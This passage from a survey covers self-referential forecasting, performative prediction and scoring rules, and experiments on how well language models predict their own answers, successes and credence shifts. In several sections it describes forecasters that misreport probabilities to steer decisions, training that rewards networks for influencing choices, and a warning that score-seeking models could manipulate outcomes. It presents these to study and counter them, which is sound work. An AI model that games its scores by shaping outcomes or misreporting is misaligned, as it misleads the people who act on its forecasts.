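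A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when a program's probability equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above 0.8, then outputs 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If that probability were anything other than 0.8, the oracle would always give the same answer, and the program's output would make that answer wrong. So the probability must be 0.8, which means the oracle answers "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20%.

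A forecast of 0.8 for this program stays correct however many times the program runs. The program can't make the forecast wrong because it receives only the answers to comparisons, not the figure itself. Repeating a comparison doesn't reveal any other random answer, because each answer is drawn separately. If the program could read the number 0.8 and were set to output 0 whenever the forecast was at least 0.8, it would always output 0 and the forecast would be wrong.

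The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as does the 2013 proof about self-knowledge. Fallenstein and colleagues also show how an agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question. Suppose the expected payoffs are 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a helper program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. That probability is (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65, so the agent chooses action 1. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the choice can be random. In Matching Pennies, both agents choose heads half the time. In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

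No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but programs can approach some reflective oracles in the limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this to describe strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know which game they are playing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions and observations. If an agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world, with the agent in it, its predictions converge to the correct probabilities. An agent can also treat its own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two copies of such an agent can cooperate because each expects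 the other to make the same choice.

### When an inaccurate forecast scores better

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces economists' worry about published forecasts to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct.

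Machine-learning researchers call this kind of forecasting performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and distinguished two goals. A forecast is performatively stable if, given the outcomes it produced, no other forecast would have scored better. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. Caie's rule requires credences to be performatively optimal.

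Suppose announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.7p. The only correct forecast is then 2/3, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.7p.

| Announced probability | Resulting chance | Gap | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The expected penalty is the squared gap between the announced chance and the resulting chance f, plus f(1 − f), which measures how unpredictable the event is. Announcing 1 adds 0.01 to the penalty for inaccuracy, but it makes the bank run so likely that f(1 − f) falls to 0.09, from 0.222 under the accurate forecast. Even announcing 0, which is off by 20 percentage points, scores better than the accurate forecast.

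*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that this is the normal case. Under the Brier score, a small increase in a correct forecast p changes the expected penalty at a rate of b(1 − 2p), where b is the slope of the response function at p. The forecaster can therefore gain by moving slightly away from p unless p = 1/2 or b = 0. In the example, the rate is 0.7 × (1 − 4/3), or about −0.23, so each extra percentage point lowers the expected penalty by about 0.0023.

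When a forecast only weakly influences its outcome, the error is small. If the chance is 0.6 + 0.1p, the correct forecast is again 2/3, but the best-scoring one is 0.6875, which makes the chance about 0.669. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is never more than half the largest slope of the chance as a function of the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random response functions, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities.

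For yes-or-no questions, choosing a different strictly proper score can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a correct one as we like, provided we know a limit on the slope. But these scores make errors matter far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep errors below about one percentage point with slopes of up to 0.7, the score that Oesterheld and colleagues construct would penalize a small misstatement near 2/3 almost 4,000 times as heavily as the same misstatement near 1/2. For questions with three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper score works.

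Stable forecasts can still be very uninformative. If announcing a forecast p makes the chance of an event 0.1 + 0.8p, the only correct forecast is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower expected penalty, down to 0.1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable choice can be the one with the highest expected penalty. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that people who deploy a model usually want the optimal choice, and treats stability mainly as an approximation to it. That makes sense for a model that recommends treatments, because better outcomes are the goal, but it seems wrong for a program that is supposed to report how likely a bank run is.

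### Training that doesn't reward influence

Retraining removes the incentive if each new forecast is fitted to outcomes that earlier forecasts produced. In the bank example, a program that starts at 0 and repeatedly moves to the observed frequency next publishes about 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438. Each round multiplies its distance from 2/3 by 0.7, so after ten rounds it is within 0.02. If the slope is 1 or more, the forecasts may not settle. With many parameters, even finding a stable model can then be computationally hard, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses.

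*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this obstacle by using many models instead of one. One of its examples is essentially the noon sentence. The forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever if the model is retrained on only the latest outcome, but approaches 1/2, like the share rule, if it is retrained on all past outcomes. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The paper proves that if a developer saves every model such an algorithm produces and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable, whatever effect its predictions have. For the noon sentence, the mixture's average penalty is about 0.25, and no fixed figure would have done better on the same outcomes, though every individual figure is still on the wrong side of 1/2.

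The same limit applies to Perdomo's theorem that a program can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however its forecasts affect the outcomes. The theorem covers only calibration tests that some algorithm can pass on every sequence, such as continuous tests, so it doesn't contradict the proof about the noon sentence. It doesn't cover a test that sharply separates forecasts below 1/2 from the rest, because on a series of noon sentences every forecaster fails in at least one of the two groups.

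Some uses need more than calibration. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies sets of answers that should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. If L, a measure of influence, is below 1, a program can learn such sets, but the data it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². That is about 11 times the usual amount at L = 0.7 and 100 times at L = 0.9. At L = 1 or more, no method can guarantee this coverage without making the sets uselessly large.

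Another approach is to make the forecast conditional. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 1/2. If distancing always prevents the cases and they always occur without it, no unconditional forecast is correct. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. In general, conditional forecasts solve the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. For the noon sentence, the condition would have to be the published figure, and the conditional forecast would only restate the sentence.

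Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a decision maker picks whichever of two actions looks more likely to succeed. The true chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25. An adviser who reports them honestly has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the adviser instead reports 0.2 for the better action and still reports 0.25 for the worse one, the decision maker picks the worse action, and the adviser's expected penalty falls to 0.1875.

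Hudson's solution is to use two advisers and score each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Making the outcome more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains from it. Hudson tested this on small neural networks that made predictions about eight possible actions. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, their predictions about the chosen action became more accurate, but their predictions about the other actions became less accurate. Training with the competitive score improved both and could also remove manipulation a network had already learned.

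A similar subtraction works in the bank example if depositors react to the average of two programs' forecasts. If both programs announce 1, the chance is 0.9. If one then moves to 0.9, the chance falls to 0.865, so its error is 0.035 and its rival's is 0.135. If both announce 2/3, neither can gain by changing its forecast.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the chance it produces. One way to estimate this is to apply the same forecast p to two independent events with the same chance, record their outcomes y₁ and y₂, and multiply the errors (p − y₁) and (p − y₂). The average of this product is the squared gap, so in the bank example announcing 1 would get a penalty of 0.01 and announcing 2/3 would get none. But a developer can't observe two independent versions of the same election.

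These methods matter more now that developers train language models as forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several strictly proper scores as rewards for trial-and-error training. The scores all favor the same honest forecast as long as forecasts can't affect the outcomes, which is always true for questions about past events. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past events might still learn to seek good scores in general, and then influence the outcomes to get them once people act on its forecasts.

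### What a self-predicting program would need

A program that forecasts its own output has an advantage over one that forecasts a bank run, because it can keep its random draw hidden until the output appears. Suppose a program reads a forecast x of the probability that it will answer "Yes", then answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 − 0.5x. A forecast of 0.6 is correct, and the program can know this without making it wrong. But if the program answers "No" whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and "Yes" otherwise, its output isn't random and no forecast is correct. So hidden randomness helps only if the program's probabilities change continuously with the forecast, or if the program can't read the exact forecast, as with a reflective oracle.

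Public forecasts affect outcomes because people see them, so they can't be kept secret. A correct forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if people's response is continuous, and institutions often use cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a student's chance is 0.9 with help and 0.7 without it. No forecast is correct, because any forecast below 0.8 makes the chance 0.9 and any other forecast makes it 0.7. The school could instead ask for separate forecasts with and without help, or let the probability of offering help fall gradually as the forecast rises.

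The developer also has to avoid rewarding programs for influencing outcomes after training. If a company tests many programs in public use and keeps the one with the best record, a program that always announces 1 in the bank example will beat an honest one, because its penalty is 0.1 and the honest program's is 0.222. This can happen even if each program was trained with the outcomes held fixed.

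Even when a program meets all these conditions, more than one forecast may be correct. In another bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. Repeated retraining moves any starting forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any above 0.6 to 0.9. A program that starts at 0.55 will therefore calm the depositors, while one that starts at 0.65 will probably cause a run. Both end up calibrated, with the same expected penalty of 0.09, so the developer needs a reason other than accuracy to prefer the first.

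## What language models know about their own future answers

The forecasting program in the noon example can read its own code, estimate what it will publish and work out what follows. People now ask language models for forecasts, and researchers have begun to measure how well these models predict what they will write, whether they will succeed at a task, and how their credences will change as they reason or receive evidence. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. Hardly anyone has studied the case behind the paradoxes, where a model's answer determines whether that answer is right.

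### Predicting what it will write

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the first one's answers. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the second model predicted them, which suggested that it had information about itself that its behavior doesn't reveal. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four open models. On categories of behavior that the training didn't cover, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 43%. Qwen3-30B improved from 34% to 70%, and the other two models gained about 10 percentage points each.

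Language models can predict their own answers to some extent without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested whether models could say which word would appear at a given position, from first to tenth, in their reply to a prompt. The models had to answer immediately, so they couldn't draft the reply and count. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Naphade and colleagues also trained a small model to reply to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although the training never included that question.

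One explanation is that the model partly simulates its own reply. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder's result is consistent with this. A model that processes a prompt as if it were about to reply may already have the information it needs to describe the reply, without also needing a representation of its own beliefs. Simulation would be enough for the noon sentence, because its truth depends only on which figure the program publishes.

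Researchers who study language models use the word "introspection" for self-reports that depend on a model's internal states, not for certainty about one's own credences. Many also require privileged access, meaning that the report must draw on something an outsider with the same text couldn't use. Several apparent successes fail this test. Song, Hu and Mahowald compared models' judgments about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

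Another example is sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. An earlier study found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The self-reports were no more accurate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it seems to infer the setting from the text.

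The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who added a pattern representing some concept to a model's internal activity. Claude models could sometimes report that something had altered their internal states, which an outsider couldn't tell from the prompt. But Singh and colleagues doubt that the models were monitoring those states. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, but four open models often reported an internal intervention in these trials too, so they may simply detect that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect an intervention without being able to identify the concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey suggests that models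 in the self-prediction experiments are better at predicting themselves because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate awareness of how they process information.

Predicting a general tendency is harder than predicting one reply. Blandfort and Pawar measured how models behave in nine evaluations, then asked them to predict the results. In one, a model had to predict, for each of many school and university subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The tests covered nine underlying models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

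| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only the type of situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts itself from its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model predicts it from the same results | 0.28 |
| The model predicts itself after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts "capable AI agents in general" from the same questions | 0.28 |
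| Other models' predictions about themselves from the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Even when a model was given the exact questions, its answers fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Yet in some evaluations most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved its predictions. Frontier models did not do detectably better.

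Training didn't remove this difference between single replies and general tendencies. It raised Llama's accuracy on single replies from 46% to 74%, but its correlation for general tendencies only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model's next reply is already represented in the computation that produces it, while its average behavior over many situations isn't represented in any one computation. The noon sentence is about a single reply, so the more favorable results apply to it. A question about how often a model's forecasts are right would require knowledge of its general tendencies.

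### Predicting whether it will succeed

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) examines whether a model can predict, before answering a question, that it knows the answer. Recent experiments with longer tasks are less encouraging.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

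In a second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row. It earned $1 for each accepted task that it solved and lost $1 for each that it failed. The experimenters chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect self-prediction would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT 4.1 barely changed its behavior as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It became more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could solve, and like every other model it continued to predict success more than half the time.

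Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their success better once they have started work, using 499 software tasks and asking for a new probability after each step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

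Overconfident estimates can still be useful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' confidence helps to rank tasks by their likelihood of success, but that users must correct it before reading it as a probability. Just as Egan and Elga's hiker could use a compass that always pointed south, a developer can learn that "77%" from a certain agent means 22%. But the corrected probability is the developer's belief, and the agent may still act on the original 77%.

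*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets out a more direct target for training. At every step t, the agent states a confidence cₜ that should match its chance of eventual success given everything so far:

$$c_t \approx P(\text{success} \mid \text{history up to } t).$$

The prediction target is eventual success because a long task can have many good routes, which often makes it unclear whether an individual step is "correct". An agent trained only to predict accurately could do so by predicting failure and then failing, so its training also has to reward success.

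How often a model guesses when it lacks the answer measures its willingness to abstain, not its ability to predict its own answers. A model might correctly estimate that it has a 20% chance of being right and guess anyway, while a model that declined every question would never guess, even if it couldn't predict its own accuracy at all.

### Predicting how its credences will change

If a reasoner satisfies the averaged form of Reflection at every step, its credences form a martingale. Researchers can look for violations by checking whether a model's credences drift in a predictable direction, without asking the model what it expects.

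*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the idea with a drug trial. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have reported whether their headaches went away. We can ask a model how likely the next patient is to recover, or we can first have it invent results for some of the missing patients and then ask. Because the invented results add no evidence, the second procedure's answers, averaged over many repetitions, should match the first answer. If they don't, the model has changed its prediction just by generating its own data, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

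The tests covered models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with Llama 2 and Mistral, and used artificial data. Given 50 results like those of a biased coin, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had a small model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and calculated its exact probabilities for each option. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They then trained the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones, which sharply reduced the drift.

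This made the model more consistent, but not always better calibrated. On one set of science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 when the untrained model answered directly. For the trained model, it was 0.194 with one sample answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five. A model that is always certain of the same wrong answer passes the martingale test perfectly. A model whose own answers shift its probabilities can pass too. Suppose its probability for "Yes" is 1/2, rises to 2/3 after it happens to say "Yes", and falls to 1/3 after it says "No". The average is still 1/2, although the model has learned nothing about the question in either case.

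He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied credences during reasoning. Their score is the slope M in the equation

$$\text{change in credence} = M \times \text{starting credence} + \text{constant}.$$

If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a credence of 0.8 tends to rise to 0.83, and a credence of 0.3 tends to fall to 0.28. The model moves further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the credence it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, M was positive in 51 of 54 setups. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for disputed opinions. In forecasting, setups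 where M was further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

Changes in a model's credence can be predictable even when the slope, M, is zero. If the credence rose by 0.05 at every step, whatever its starting point, M would be zero but the next change would be easy to predict. The Sonnet models' growing overconfidence is partly a drift of this kind, and the slope alone might not reveal it.

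Measurement errors also affect the score. Suppose a rational reasoner's credences vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the first measurement is too high by chance, the second will probably be lower, even if the credence hasn't changed. The expected slope is then

$$-\frac{0.1^2}{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = -0.2,$$

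which looks like overreaction to evidence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, corrected for this bias and still found overreaction. They had five frontier models choose laboratory experiments in simulated searches for better proteins, catalysts and other materials. The models' credences moved too far when results arrived, most of all after the first batch.

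The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without looking for new evidence, whereas Akke and colleagues kept supplying data. Independent measurement errors can't explain the entrenchment, since they push the slope in the opposite direction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had not yet been trained as assistants, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more coherently.

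All these tests measure what an observer could predict about a model's credences, without having the model make the prediction. Naphade and colleagues came closer to doing that with ethical dilemmas. They recorded how often a model chose each of two actions after reasoning. Then, without letting it reason first, they asked it to predict what it would choose after reasoning. They also asked for its immediate choice. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate choices were.

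The model may therefore have known something about what its reasoning would conclude. But being asked for a prediction might also have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller model and found that the request spread its attention more widely over the text, which they think leads to a broader analysis. Asking the model what a careful adviser would choose would help separate the two explanations. If that question worked equally well, the improvement wouldn't show self-knowledge.

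### What the numbers say about belief

These experiments measure different things. Kim and colleagues use the probabilities the model computes for its next word, Barkan and colleagues use the figures it states, and He and colleagues use another model's reading of its reasoning. A result about one may not apply to the others.

There is some reason to treat models' stated probabilities as credences, because in the settings below they are connected to what the models do. In the experiment with job offers, models made roughly the decisions that would maximize expected utility if their stated probabilities were correct. Akke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the credences models expressed in their reasoning and those implied by the experiments the models chose.

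Random sampling limits how well any model can predict its own answers. If a model answers "Yes" in 80% of runs, then even with perfect self-knowledge it could predict a single answer correctly only 80% of the time. A raw score of 60% could therefore be close to the maximum or well below it. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how well a perfect predictor could have done given their measurement noise. Models that saw the exact questions typically achieved about a quarter of that.

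It is also unclear whether a credence belongs to the model or to a single conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reasoned several times about whether a certain player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and the experimenters sampled several answers from each piece of reasoning. Two answers usually predicted each other better if they followed the same reasoning, but they were typically informative about each other even if they didn't. So separate runs share some beliefs but not others. Unless it keeps a record, a model that predicts in the morning what it will say at noon is in a similar position to one run predicting another.

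In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, the wording of the question also affected the predictions. Models predicted less harmful behavior, by 15 percentage points on average, when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question about its past behavior with reasoning switched on but refused to answer it with reasoning off. A false self-report may therefore reflect how a model was trained to talk about itself, and the experiments can't fully separate that from ignorance of its own behavior.

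A correct self-report is also weak evidence of belief. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be reliable, but the rule would not represent its own state as a state. The paradoxes can still arise without beliefs in any richer sense, because the contradictions need only a number that plays the role of a credence and reliable information about that number.

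### Questions whose truth depends on the answer

No published experiment seems to have asked language models for the probability of a sentence like "You will give this sentence a probability below 1/2" and compared their answers with what they could predict about themselves. Related work concerns sentences that refer to one another, which can form a circle without creating a paradox. Suppose Ann says that Bob's statement is false, Bob says that Cara's is false, and Cara says that at least one of the other two is telling the truth. If Cara's statement were false, Bob's would be true, which would make Cara's true. So Cara's statement must be true, which makes Bob's false and Ann's true.

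In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models puzzles of this kind, each with exactly one consistent solution. The models called them inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than similar puzzles with the same answers but no circularity. A model with this tendency might also see a paradox in the handstand question, where certainty of success and certainty of failure are both correct. These puzzles don't test self-defeating forecasts, though, because the truth of Ann's statement doesn't depend on what the model says about it.

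Training a model to predict its own behavior can change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behavior, including a measure of how readily they agree with statements. The models got better at predicting this measure, but the training also shifted it, by an average of 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. Afterward, Llama's predictions partly described its behavior before the training, while Gemma had almost reached a fixed point. A developer could measure the new behavior and train again, repeating the process as with the forecasts of a bank run. The published comparison covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether the process would settle.

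A direct test would be fairly easy to run. If an experimenter asks a model about the self-defeating sentence in 100 separate conversations, it might answer 0.4 in 70 of them and 0.6 in the other 30. Every answer would be on the wrong side of 1/2. But if the experimenter describes the setup in a new conversation and asks how often the answer will be below 1/2, the correct forecast is 70%, and giving it doesn't affect the earlier answers. Changing "below 1/2" to "at least 1/2" in the original sentence would show whether the model has trouble with self-reference in general or only with self-defeat. The experimenter could also ask, right after the model has written 0.4, whether the sentence was true. The model can then find the answer by reading the figure it just wrote.
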